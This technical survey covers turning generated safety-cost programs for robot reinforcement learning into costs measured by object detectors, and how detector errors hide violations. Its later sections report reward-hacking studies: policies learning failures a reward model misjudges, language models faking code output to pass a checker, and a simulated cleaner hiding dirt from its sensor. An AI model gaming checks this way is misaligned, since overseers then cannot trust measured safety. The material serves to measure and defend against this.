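The benchmark's alternative lidar does cast rays, but it still relies on the simulator to separate the classes. According to a comment in Safety Gym's *engine.py*, the simulator switches on only the group of objects to be detected before it casts the rays, so they pass through everything else in the scene. Walls share a group with pillars, and boxes share one with buttons, so this lidar could confuse the two classes within each pair, but otherwise its readings are already separated by class.

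*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (2022) replaced the default lidar with this kind, using 64 readings. It reports that the robot needed the richer information about shapes to meet a strict limit on violations. The sensor's geometry was more realistic, but the simulator still identified the obstacles, because it gave the robot a separate set of 64 readings for each type.

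Safety-Gymnasium describes its lidar observations as closer to what real robots receive. This is accurate about range, since the readings cover only the robot's surroundings and miss a hazard 3.5 m away. But the robot never has to identify what it has detected.

How much of PROCO would carry over to hardware therefore depends on the rule. The five speed-limit tasks involve no other objects, and a real robot can measure its joint angles directly and estimate its speed from onboard sensors. A robot could follow a rule such as "keep 0.3 m away from everything" using an ordinary lidar, as long as its task didn't require touching anything. The rules in the other 12 tasks name particular kinds of object, so a real robot would need a way to tell those objects apart.

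Xue and colleagues state a related limit, that PROCO doesn't apply if the program needs a variable that can't be inferred from the observation. They also restrict it to observations made up of described quantities and leave camera images to future work. A pixel can't be given a fixed description for the language model to use, because the same pixel can show a hazard in one frame and bare floor in the next.

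A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, could judge each picture instead. Xue and colleagues consider such models too inaccurate for this at present, and too expensive to run on every sample. Each time PROCO generates predictions, it calls `get_cost` 2.5 million times, because it starts from 50,000 recorded samples, repeats the process ten times and checks the output of five prediction models. If each call only makes a few comparisons in Python, they can all run in minutes, but 2.5 million queries to a large model would cost far more than the rest of the training.

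The short program could still run on a real robot if other software filled in the 32 numbers it needs. That software would have to find each hazard and pillar in the sensor data, estimate its distance and put the reading in the right block. If it missed a pillar, that pillar's reading would be 0, the same as for an empty floor.

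## How do detectors take the place of the simulator's object positions?

The five-line program needs the positions of the robot and the hazard at every step. The robot's position is easier to get without the simulator. An arm can calculate its gripper's position from its joint angles, and a wheeled robot can treat itself as the origin and measure everything else from there. The hazard's position usually has to come from cameras.

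The program can stay the same. A programmer can write a substitute for `sim` whose `get_body_xpos` function returns the latest estimate from the perception software. Another option is to keep a simulator running alongside the robot and copy the estimates into it. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, took the second approach with generated rewards. A language model set the terms and weights of the reward, and a planner searched for the motion that would earn the most reward in a simulated copy of the scene. On the real robot, a detector and a depth camera supplied the position of each simulated object, so the simulator state used by the reward code was only as accurate as those estimates.

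### From a phrase to a position

Suppose the hazard is an open tin of paint, 20 cm across, on a warehouse floor. Most systems would find it through roughly the same steps.

No detector can search an image for `"hazard0"`, so somebody has to replace that name with a description such as "open paint tin". An open-vocabulary detector accepts any such phrase, whereas older detectors recognise only a fixed list of classes. *BLAZER* (Das, Singh and colleagues, 2025) automates the naming by prompting GPT-4o to list the objects in the scene, given the task. This suits BLAZER, in which a language model writes motion commands for an arm, because the arm mostly needs to know about the objects it will handle. A cost program should take its list from the safety rule instead, because a hazard often has nothing to do with the task. If the task is to fetch a box, a list based on the task might include the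 box and the shelf but leave out the paint.

Yu and colleagues searched the image with F-VLM, an open-vocabulary detector. BLAZER used Molmo, a vision-language model that returns a point at the object's centre. Either could pick out the wrong object, such as a bucket, or find nothing. Detectors usually give each result a confidence score, and the designer has to choose the lowest score to accept. Lowering this threshold reduces the number of missed tins but increases the number of buckets mistaken for tins.

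The next step is to find the pixels that belong to the tin. Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, can take a point on the object and return a mask of its pixels. Masks can spill onto the background or cover only part of the object. In *Code-as-Monitor*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) trained a segmentation model called ConSeg to find the objects and parts that a constraint refers to. They scored each mask by dividing the area it shares with the correct mask by the total area the two cover together. The average was 62 per cent for whole objects and 60 per cent for parts such as handles, the best result of any model they tested, on a benchmark they built themselves.

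A depth camera then turns the mask into positions. For a pixel in column u and row v, at depth Z, the position relative to the camera is

$$X = \frac{(u-c_x)\,Z}{f}, \qquad Y = \frac{(v-c_y)\,Z}{f},$$

where f is the focal length in pixels and (c_x, c_y) is the centre of the image. Repeating this for every pixel in the mask gives a cloud of 3D points. To convert the cloud into the robot's coordinates, the software needs to know where the camera is and which way it points. If the assumed direction is wrong by 2 degrees, a tin 3 m away will appear about 10 cm from its true position.

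The cloud is also incomplete, because the camera captures only the near side of the tin. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024) mention this limitation in *Text2Reward*, where they tested a real arm on picking up and stacking cubes. Their generated reward code ran only in simulation, but the policy still needed the cubes' positions, so they estimated those positions from partial clouds made with Segment Anything and a depth camera.

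For the tin, the average of the visible points is about 8 cm closer to the camera than the true centre. If the camera is on the robot, the tin seems nearer than it is, which is a safe error. If the camera is on the opposite wall, the tin seems farther from the robot than it is, so a robot 0.25 m away would measure 0.33 m and the program would return no cost.

Fitting a box around the points reduces this error to about 5 cm but makes the estimate sensitive to outliers. A few pixels at the edge of a mask often belong to whatever is behind the object. If one of them lands on a wall a metre behind the tin, the box stretches to the wall and its centre moves by about half a metre. Yu and colleagues therefore discarded likely background points before fitting the smallest rectangle around the rest, as seen from above. They took the box's height from the highest and lowest points. BLAZER takes the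 median of the estimates from three cameras, so one bad view can't pull the result outside the range of the other two. The median will still be wrong if two cameras are wrong in the same direction.

Yu and colleagues located the table with an AprilTag, a printed marker from which software can calculate position and orientation, instead of a learned detector. Warehouse operators could mark known hazards, such as a loading dock, in the same way, but not unexpected ones, such as spilled paint.

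A box also matters for larger objects, which a centre point describes badly. Xie and colleagues adapted the prompt from *Language to Rewards* as a baseline and found that it had trouble with objects such as an ergonomic chair because it couldn't represent their surfaces. The five-line program has the same weakness. A robot could scrape the end of a 2 m shelf while the program measured 1 m to its centre. To use the box, the program would have to measure the distance to the nearest face instead.

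The substitute for `sim` also has to handle calls for objects the detector hasn't found. In the five-line program, a missing `"hazard0"` would normally raise an error, which makes the failure visible. A program that loops over a list of hazards will skip any that are missing, and if the list is empty, it returns a cost of zero without an error. Keeping the last known position for a while would help with a tin that goes out of view behind a shelf, but not with one the detector never found.

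### How often the detector runs

The simulator supplies a new object position at every step, but a large detector may be too slow to do the same. In *DreamControl*, Kalaria, Harithas and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot in simulation to pick up objects, press buttons and open drawers. On the real robot, an open-vocabulary detector called OWLv2 finds the object in the image from a camera on the neck. The software then uses the depth reading and an offset specific to the object to estimate the object's position relative to the robot's pelvis. Because OWLv2 is too slow to run continuously, the system runs it only on the first frame and keeps that estimate for the rest of the task.

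The estimate becomes wrong as soon as the pelvis moves. If the robot leans 10 cm forward, the object is 10 cm closer but its recorded position stays the same. To limit the error, Kalaria and colleagues froze the robot's lower body in most tasks that involved an object, and penalised base movement during training. They describe this as a limit of perception, not of their training method, and suggest that a policy trained to work directly from vision could avoid it.

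A warehouse robot can't stand still, but it could use its wheel sensors to correct the estimate for its own movement. That might be enough for a tin that nobody touches, but it wouldn't work for a person, who could walk 0.3 m in about a fifth of a second.

Systems designed specifically for constraints handle this differently. Code-as-Monitor detects the objects and then tracks points on them, while *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) maps the scene before the robot starts work.

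| System | What it estimates for each object | When it detects or segments objects | What it updates afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLAZER | Centre, rotation and dimensions | Before the language model writes the motion commands | Nothing |
| DreamControl | Position relative to the pelvis | In the first frame | Nothing |
| Code-as-Monitor | A few 3D points | At the start of each subgoal | The positions of those points |
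| Semantic safety filter (Brunke and colleagues) | Point cloud and label | While mapping the scene | The robot's own position |

Detecting objects once is reasonable when they stay put until the robot moves them. Even then, replacing exact positions with estimates can make the robot fail more often. Given exact positions in simulation, BLAZER succeeded in 85 per cent of trials across three tasks: stacking blocks, placing a block and putting rubbish in a bin. On similar tasks with a real arm and the full perception chain, it succeeded in 14 of 30 trials. Perception probably doesn't account for the whole drop, because the scenes differed and real grasps can slip.

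In a cleaner comparison, Das and colleagues kept the simulator but replaced the exact positions with estimates from simulated cameras. BLAZER's lead over the larger language model that had generated its training data grew from about 6 percentage points to 15. Both models received estimates from the same perception chain, so the errors harmed the larger model's plans more than BLAZER's. On nine real-world tasks, BLAZER succeeded 47.8 per cent of the time and the larger model 33.3 per cent.

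### Monitor code for tracked points

Code-as-Monitor comes closest to running a generated cost program on perception. Its language model writes code for the points that the cameras can supply, so nobody has to adapt a program written for a simulator. The system works as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives images from two cameras and chooses the next subgoal. It also writes the constraints for that subgoal in words, such as "the bread must stay in the pan".
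2. ConSeg marks the relevant objects or parts in each image. The software lifts the masks into 3D and reduces each one to a few points, which it can join into lines or surfaces.
3. The software draws the points on the images and numbers them. GPT-4o then writes a Python function that takes their current and past positions and returns whether the constraints hold, with a reason.
4. A point tracker called CoTracker follows the points as the robot moves, and the function checks their positions. If a constraint fails, the robot stops and GPT-4o plans again.

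For the paint tin, a function in this format could be:

```python
def constraint_monitor(end_effector, element_position, is_finished):
    tin = element_position[-1, 0]     # latest points on object 0
    gaps = np.linalg.norm(tin - end_effector[-1], axis=1)
    return bool(gaps.min() >= 0.3), "keep 0.3 m from the paint tin"
```

Before the robot moves, the software runs every branch of the function on the current positions and has GPT-4o rewrite the function if there is an error. This catches crashes, but a function with the wrong threshold would still run without an error. Zhou and colleagues set thresholds by hand for common tasks and had the language model choose them for unfamiliar ones. They leave the effect of different thresholds under varied conditions to future work.

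The largest hardware test of Code-as-Monitor used a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand. People moved the target object while the hand was reaching for it, or took it out of the hand afterwards. The grasping policy alone failed every trial because it didn't adjust to changes. With Code-as-Monitor, it succeeded in 95 per cent of 240 trials. The comparison system, DoReMi, which repeatedly sends images to a vision-language model to check for failures, reached 74 per cent. Code-as-Monitor succeeded in 92 per cent of the trials with transparent objects, which are often difficult for depth cameras.

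The results were less consistent when the scene was crowded or the task was longer. The arm cleared a cluttered table of everything except toy animals in 6 of 10 trials, compared with 1 of 10 for DoReMi. When Zhou and colleagues tracked whole objects or parts instead of a few points, the arm succeeded in 2 of 10. They attribute this to inaccurate 3D positions, slow tracking, and the difficulty of writing arithmetic for whole objects.

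Tracking also failed in one of the simulated tasks. A robot had to sweep blocks into a marked area and stop when about half of the 40 blocks were inside. Although nobody disturbed the blocks, Code-as-Monitor succeeded only 75 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for DoReMi. Zhou and colleagues attribute Code-as-Monitor's failures to tracked points being so close together that the tracker confused them, which made the counts inconsistent.

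A similar mix-up could be serious for a safety rule. If the tracker moved the tin's points onto a bucket beside it, the function would return a plausible distance to the wrong object. Objects that pass in front of the tin could also cause errors. If the gripper covered a tracked point, the depth camera would measure the distance to the gripper, and the tin would seem to jump towards the robot.

A second camera helps when something blocks the view. When Zhou and colleagues removed one of the two views in a simulated book-shelving task, the robot's average success rate fell from 65 to 40 per cent. Some objects were partly hidden, and the language model misread some surfaces as lines and some lines as points.

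The choice of points mattered almost as much. ReKep, a 2024 system by Huang and colleagues, also expresses a task as constraints on points, and an optimiser finds actions that satisfy them. It picks the points by grouping features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. When Zhou and colleagues selected points this way in Code-as-Monitor, success on the book task fell from 65 to 42.5 per cent. To tell whether a book is upright, the code needs two points along its edge, and DINOv2 didn't reliably provide them. In undisturbed trials on three simulated tasks, ReKep succeeded 20 to 40 per cent of the time without a monitor and 50 to 70 per cent with Code-as-Monitor. Each of these ReKep figures comes from only ten trials, run by Code-as-Monitor's developers.

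Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the monitor misses a broken constraint. They argue that a success rate for judging failures doesn't apply to code that runs continuously. For a safety rule, though, the miss rate would be more useful than the task success rate, which also depends on the grasp and the new plan. Running the function in a simulator on both the true and estimated positions would give the miss rate.

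The monitor can also miss new objects, because ConSeg runs only at the start of each subgoal. If somebody put a second tin of paint on the table halfway through a subgoal, the tin would have no points, and the function would have no variable for it. The points also describe only position and movement. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a tap left partly open, where the points would capture neither the flowing water nor its sound.

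### A labelled map and a safety filter

Brunke and colleagues work on rules that people rarely think to write down, such as not carrying a cup of water above a laptop. A collision detector wouldn't prevent this, because the space above the laptop is empty.

The software builds the map from 50 to 200 colour and depth images of the scene, taken from different positions. It segments each image and merges the pieces that seem to belong to the same object. It then uses CLIP, a model that can compare images with text, to give each object the best-matching label from a standard list of indoor objects. Even an object that isn't on the list gets one of these labels. A wrong label can remove a rule. If the laptop were labelled as a box, for example, GPT-4o might not produce a rule to keep water away from it.

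In this system, GPT-4o judges whether relationships such as "above" or "under" are unsafe between the object in the gripper and each object on the map, rather than writing code. The software repeats each query several times and takes the majority answer. Further queries determine whether the robot should be more cautious near an object and whether it may rotate what it is holding.

On a test set of more than 50 constraints, this method found 99 per cent of the correct ones, but only 60 per cent of the constraints it produced were correct. When GPT-4o had to list all the constraints at once, the figures were 78 and 29 per cent. These are translation errors, and most made the robot too cautious. Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt until it did well enough on their validation data, so the method's accuracy on new scenes could be lower.

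The software turns "above the laptop" into a region by extending the laptop's point cloud upwards, beyond the arm's reach, and fitting a smooth shape around it. In the shape's own coordinates, the formula is

$$g(x,y,z) = \left(\left(\frac{x}{a_x}\right)^{2/\epsilon_2} + \left(\frac{y}{a_y}\right)^{2/\epsilon_2}\right)^{\epsilon_2/\epsilon_1} + \left(\frac{z}{a_z}\right)^{2/\epsilon_1}.$$

The three values of `a` determine the shape's size, and the two values of ε determine how rounded or box-like it is. If both ε values are 1, the shape is an ellipsoid. The gripper is inside the forbidden region when g is less than 1, so the equivalent cost program would be `1.0 if g < 1 else 0.0`.

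The safety filter uses this region to change unsafe commands before they reach the arm. At each step, it finds the joint velocities closest to the commanded ones that satisfy its control barrier functions, which limit how fast the arm may approach a boundary. For a cup of water near books, the cautious setting reduced the permitted approach speed to a quarter of its usual value.

Brunke and colleagues tested the filter on a real robot arm in three tabletop scenes, with 40 remotely controlled movements for each method. Without a filter, the arm broke a constraint on 11 to 70 per cent of time steps, depending on the scene and the object in the gripper. With a filter for only collisions and the robot's own limits, it did so on 0 to 65 per cent. With the full filter, it never broke a constraint. They also used the full filter in a real kitchen, where it stopped learned policies from putting a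 metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove.

The test found zero violations, but it counted only violations of the constraints that the system had derived from its own map and GPT-4o's answers. If the map had placed the laptop 5 cm too far to the left, the filter would have protected the wrong region and the test would still have recorded no violations. The result is good evidence that the filter enforces the constraints it receives, but it doesn't show how accurately those constraints match the real scene.

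The map can also go out of date. The filter runs 45 times a second, but only the robot's own position is updated that often. If somebody slid the laptop half a metre along the table, the filter would still keep the cup away from the laptop's old position and would allow the cup above the new one. In the experiments, only the robot moved anything, and Brunke and colleagues leave changing environments to future work.

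## How does a detector error become a constraint violation?

A laptop that has moved half a metre produces a large position error, but an error of a few centimetres can also hide a violation when the robot is near the threshold. For a distance rule, a designer can calculate how often an error hides a violation at one step, then work out the effect on the total over an episode.

### One step

As an illustration, suppose a robot is 0.25 m from the paint tin, closer than the 0.3 m the rule allows. Its perception software measures the distance with a Gaussian error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.05 m. The program returns no cost if the error is +0.05 m or more, which is one standard deviation. The probability of missing the violation is therefore

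$$P(\text{miss}) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.30-0.25}{0.05}\right) = 1-\Phi(1) \approx 0.16,$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

With a safety margin of 0.10 m, the program assigns a cost below 0.40 m instead. It then misses the violation only if the error is at least three standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.001. The margin also creates more false alarms. A robot at 0.35 m obeys the rule, but the probability that the program assigns it a cost rises from 0.16 to 0.84.

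Averaging frames reduces the error without adding a margin, as long as the errors in different frames are independent. The average of nine measurements has a standard deviation of 0.05/√9, or about 0.017 m, so the probability of a miss again falls to about 0.001. But at 20 frames a second, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels 0.2 m between the first frame and the ninth.

Averaging does not remove a constant bias and can make the result worse. If the camera were on the opposite wall, the tin would seem about 8 cm too far away and the measurements would cluster around 0.33 m. The program would miss the violation 73 per cent of the time with one frame and 96 per cent of the time with nine, because averaging brings the estimate closer to 0.33 m, which is above the 0.30 m threshold. Adding a margin of 0.10 m would raise the threshold to 0.40 m and cut the miss rate with one frame to about 8 per cent.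 The designer has to know roughly how large the bias is to choose the margin.

If the detector doesn't find the tin, the program has no distance to compare with a threshold. A detector that finds the tin in 90 per cent of frames leaves at least a 10 per cent chance of a miss in a single frame, however wide the margin. A second frame would cut this to 1 per cent only if the failures were independent, and they usually aren't, because a detector that overlooks a tin in shadow will probably overlook it again a twentieth of a second later. If a rule depends on earlier events, a single missed detection can also cause errors in later steps.

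### A whole episode

Let c be the true cost at a step and ĉ the measured cost, each either 0 or 1. Then

$$c = \hat c + c\,(1-\hat c) - (1-c)\,\hat c.$$

The term c(1 − ĉ) equals 1 only when the program misses a violation, and (1 − c)ĉ equals 1 only when it raises a false alarm. Adding up all the steps in an episode and taking the expected value gives

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \mathbb{E}[\hat C] + \mathbb{E}[M] - \mathbb{E}[F],$$

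where C is the true cost of the episode, Ĉ the measured cost, M the number of missed violations and F the number of false alarms. This is true for any detector and any policy. A learner that meets a budget of d on measured cost has only ensured that the true cost is at most d plus the expected misses minus the expected false alarms.

It is often easier to work with rates. Let recall, ρ, be the share of violating steps that the program flags, and let f be the share of safe steps that it flags by mistake. In an episode of T steps, the expected measured cost is ρC + f(T − C), with C now standing for the expected true cost. If the learner uses up its whole budget, then

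$$C = \frac{d - fT}{\rho - f}.$$

The following figures illustrate this for a budget of 25 and an episode of 1,000 steps.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | True cost when measured cost is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 25 |
| 90% | 0% | 28 |
| 50% | 0% | 50 |
| 90% | 1% | 17 |
| 50% | 1% | 31 |
| Any above 3% | 3% | No policy can meet the budget |

At a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, a perfectly safe policy would have a measured cost of about 30. The multiplier λ would keep growing because the average measured cost would never fall below 25, and the agent would give up more and more reward for violations it wasn't committing.

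In the row with a true cost of 17, false alarms add more to the total than misses remove. But a false alarm in an empty aisle does nothing for a person whom the robot passed too closely. Because the errors offset each other only in the total, a measured total close to the true one is weak evidence that the detector is accurate.

A false alarm caused by a safety margin is less of a problem than a random one, because the robot can avoid it by keeping farther from the hazard. Programs that pass the acceptance test in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* flag 10 to 30 per cent of safe samples, so a thousand safe steps would have a measured cost of 100 to 300. If those alarms came from a safety margin, a policy could still get under a budget of 25 by changing its route, which would be impossible if they occurred at random.

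If recall stayed constant, the designer could correct for it. With 90 per cent recall and no false alarms, a budget of 22.5 on measured cost would keep the true cost at 25. The correction fails if training changes the recall.

### Why recall can fall during training

A Lagrangian method subtracts λ only for violations that the program detects, so if two violations save the robot the same amount of time, training favours the one the program misses. This happens even if the agent has no information about the detector, because the agent only repeats whatever earned the higher score.

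Suppose there are two tins of paint, one under a lamp and one in shadow, with a shortcut past each. The detector finds the lit tin in 95 per cent of frames and the shaded one in 10 per cent. If 90 per cent of the violations in the old recordings happened at the lit tin, recall on those recordings is 86.5 per cent. If 90 per cent of violations happen at the shaded tin after training, recall falls to 18.5 per cent, although the detector is unchanged. A measured cost of 25 then corresponds to a true cost of 135, but using the old recall would give an estimate of 29.

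Increasing the penalty doesn't help if the program never detects the violation. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a budget of 0. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. A cost model trained without examples of the unsafe event predicts a cost of 0 for both. The policy stays unsafe even if the algorithm adjusts the penalty multiplier using the true cost, because the multiplier grows without limit but is applied to a predicted cost of 0. The paper concludes that recall has to be high on the states the policy visits.

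### Tests on rewards

These arguments show that a policy could move into a detector's blind spots, but not how often this happens. The closest direct test on robots used a learned reward instead of a cost. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned policies for a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that judges from video frames whether the robot has completed an instruction. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's record of task completion.

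Training on Robometer's scores raised the arm's success rate at opening the correct drawer by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2 per cent. But it also raised the share of attempts in which the arm failed and opened the wrong drawer further, by 10.9 points from 14.1 per cent. Training on the simulator's record raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. Only the reward differed, so this is good evidence that the policy learned the mistake from Robometer's errors.

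The effect also appeared when Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a real arm without further training, with 120 trials for each condition. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 per cent before fine-tuning to 24.2 per cent after fine-tuning with Robometer, compared with 10.0 per cent after fine-tuning on the simulator's record. The size of the difference between the two rewards' failure rates is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 25 percentage points.

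Robometer had looked accurate before training. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85 at telling successes from failures overall, but only 0.54 at telling successes from wrong-drawer failures. The overall score was high because most failures were attempts that achieved very little, which were easy to recognise. Similarly, a hazard detector could have high average recall and still often miss one kind of hazard.

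Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that rewards a policy for its score and penalises it for departing from its starting behaviour. The best policy under that objective is

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where τ is an attempt, π₀ the starting policy, r the score and β the strength of the penalty for change. When training changes the policy only slightly, a type of attempt becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the attempts it competes with. Wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61, slightly below successes at 0.64 but well above the overall average of 0.32. Training therefore converted other failures into both.

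In a stacking task, the rule also correctly predicted which of three arrangements of blocks would lead the robot to stack the wrong one. Wrong-block stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. The rule's prediction was right in each of nine training studies, and Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training.

The formula also gives an idea of what could happen with costs, which Luo and colleagues didn't test. Replace r with the task reward minus λ times the measured cost. Suppose each attempt contains at most one violating step, detected and missed violations earn the same task reward, and the policy can steer towards the missed ones. Training then multiplies the ratio of missed to detected violations by exp(λ/β), so recall changes from ρ to

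$$\rho' = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)\,e^{\lambda/\beta}}.$$

Recall would fall from 90 per cent to 77 per cent if λ/β were 1, and to 31 per cent if it were 3. A larger multiplier would make violations rarer, but the detector would miss a larger share of those that remained. Real training follows the formula only approximately, because a policy can learn behaviour that it never showed at the start.

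A policy can steer towards misses only if they follow a pattern. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by putting errors into the program that checked answers from language models learning to add and subtract decimals. Moderate random errors slowed training but barely affected the final accuracy. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100 per cent by about step 50, and learning stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write imitation code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes, and accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

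Accepting a wrong answer is the counterpart of missing a violation, so these results support the distinction between random noise and a blind spot. But the reassuring result for random errors only partly applies to a budget. Random errors shrink the reward gap between right and wrong answers, though right answers still earn more on average. With a budget, missing half of all violations at random doubles the true cost the agent can accumulate.

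An agent may also be able to hide things from its own sensor. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated cleaner on a 25-square grid with four dirty squares. The reward came from a sensor that counted the squares that didn't look dirty. The agent could carry dirt to a bin or put a rug over it. After training, it covered two of the dirty squares and delivered nothing to the bin, for a sensor score of 23 and a true score of 0.

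Osei then penalised covering dirt and picking it up without delivering it. The new agent stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four pieces, but its sensor score was still 23. On this grid, the sensor's count always rises over an episode by the number of pieces delivered plus the number covered or left undelivered. The experiment used a single layout, and the second agent also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The penalty depended on the simulator's exact record of what the agent had done with the dirt. A robot that kept its hazard out of the camera's view would be harder to penalise, because the same camera would have to detect that it had done so.

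### Harder failures without exploitation

Recall can also fall when the detector plays no part in training. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm put a cube in a tray while a vision-language model judged the final image from a low camera. They trained the policy only on attempts that the simulator confirmed as successful. They recorded the vision-language model's answers but never used them, so the policy couldn't have learned to fool it.

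They looked closely at attempts that ended with the gripper still holding the cube above the tray floor, which they call hovers. Training made these much rarer but also harder to detect:

| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the model judged successful | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Attempts with an undetected hover | 5.0% | 0.9% |

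The tray's rim explains most of this. When the cube hovers below the rim, the camera can't see the gap under the cube. In a separate test, the vision-language model wrongly passed 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. Training eliminated more of the hovers above the rim than below it, so the share below the rim rose from 31 to 53 per cent.

Applying the old recall of 69 per cent to the new policy would underestimate how often hovers occur. After training, the model correctly flagged a hover in about 0.9 per cent of attempts. Dividing that by the old recall gives an estimate of 1.3 per cent, but the true figure was about 1.8 per cent.

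Guan and colleagues found the effect with one task, one camera position, one vision-language model and a scripted controller with only a few adjustable settings. A neural network policy might behave differently. Refitting the controller's settings to all attempts, successful or not, raised the miss rate to 41 per cent by itself, so part of the change came from the training procedure. The result is still a reason not to blame every drop in recall on exploitation or treat it as a drop in safety, since undetected failures per attempt fell by more than 80 per cent.

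### Costs that are too low without a detector

None of these experiments trained a robot to keep costs computed from an object detector's output within a budget. Research on constrained reinforcement learning shows, though, what happens when the cost is too low for reasons other than detector error.

Li, Ruan and Geng, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, studied costs inferred from comparisons. An annotator chooses the safer of two recorded episodes and labels each as safe or unsafe. The usual approach, the Bradley–Terry model, treats the probability of preferring episode 1 as

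$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2) - \hat C(\tau_1)\big),$$

where Ĉ is the estimated cost of an episode and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model can rank episodes well under this formula and still get the average cost wrong. Suppose nine episodes cost 10 each and a tenth costs 200, for an average of 29. A model that correctly ranks the tenth as the worst but estimates its cost at 40 would put the average at 13, comfortably within a budget of 25. Li and colleagues argue that such extreme episodes are common because one violation often leads to others.

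The PbCRL paper compares true costs after training on three navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, averaged over five seeds. Its method, PbCRL, raises the estimated cost of unsafe episodes.

| Task | Cost limit | Trained on the true cost | Standard preference model | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

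With the standard model, the agents exceeded the limits by 20 to 35 per cent, even though their training had converged on policies that satisfied the inferred constraint. The excess was smaller on three speed-limit tasks, and on one of them the agent stayed within the limit. Another method, RLSF, probably overestimated the cost. On the Button task, its agent had a true cost of only 4.3 but a reward of −2.0, compared with 9.0 for the agent trained on the true cost.

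Old data also caused the true cost to exceed its limit. When Li and colleagues trained PbCRL's cost model only on episodes collected in advance, the true cost on the Goal task was 22.7, above the limit of 20. It fell to 18.5 when they added labels for episodes from the policy being trained. During training, PbCRL also compares the share of episodes it predicts to be unsafe with the share the annotator labels unsafe, and adjusts the cost model until the two match. This match is useful but can hide errors, because missed unsafe episodes and false alarms cancel out when they are equally common.

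A learner can underestimate cost even if every individual cost is exact. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in the critic, which predicts future cost. When an agent is over budget, it looks for the action with the lowest predicted cost, and that prediction is often low partly by chance. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9. The critic then uses this low figure to estimate the cost of earlier steps, so the underestimate spreads to them.

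Gao and colleagues compared the costs predicted by the critics of two established algorithms with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes, and found that the critics consistently underestimated it. Their remedy, MICE, stores unsafe states the agent has encountered and adds extra cost near them. With a budget of 25 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the predictions moved close to the true values and violations fell. Adding a fixed cost everywhere worked less well, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3.

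Neither PbCRL nor MICE uses an object detector. Gao and colleagues note that their simulator provides noiseless costs and that real costs may be less reliable. MICE stores a state only if its cost is positive, so a violation the detector missed would never enter its memory. The critic's bias would then add to the detector's, since both make the cost look lower than it is.

### Logging true and measured cost together

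In simulation, measuring the detector's effect takes only a few extra lines. The simulator renders the images that the robot's camera would capture, the perception software processes them, and the same cost program runs twice at each step:

```python
true, measured = cost(sim), cost(perceived)
violations += true
missed += true > measured
false_alarms += measured > true
```

Here `perceived` replaces `sim` and returns the detector's estimates. It should return the estimate the robot would have at that moment, even if that estimate is 0.2 s old, so that delays also count as errors.

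The designer should reset the counts and recompute both error rates after each round of training, using new episodes from the current policy. A fixed test set would miss changes in the states the policy visits. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, scores a learned cost model on 30,000 steps of random movement through a maze. The model identified only 20 to 30 per cent of the hazardous states after initial training and improved later, but a trained policy may visit very different parts of the maze from a random one.

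Guan and colleagues recommend reporting misses per attempt alongside the miss rate, because either can improve while the other gets worse. The report should also give the number of violations, because a detector that catches ten out of ten independent violations could still have a miss rate as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Consecutive steps aren't independent, so 30 misses in a row beside one hidden tin count as little more than one observation. The miss rate is undefined when there are no violations, as on two speed-limit tasks in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026). The designer can create violations for testing by placing the simulated robot just inside the threshold, in varied lighting and with objects partly in the way.

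Recall can fall for more than one reason, and training a second policy on the true cost, from the same starting point and with the same budget, can help separate them. If recall falls for both policies, the remaining violations have probably become harder to detect. If it falls only for the policy trained on measured cost, that policy is probably moving into situations where the detector misses violations. This comparison would also provide the direct test on costs that the reward experiments do not.

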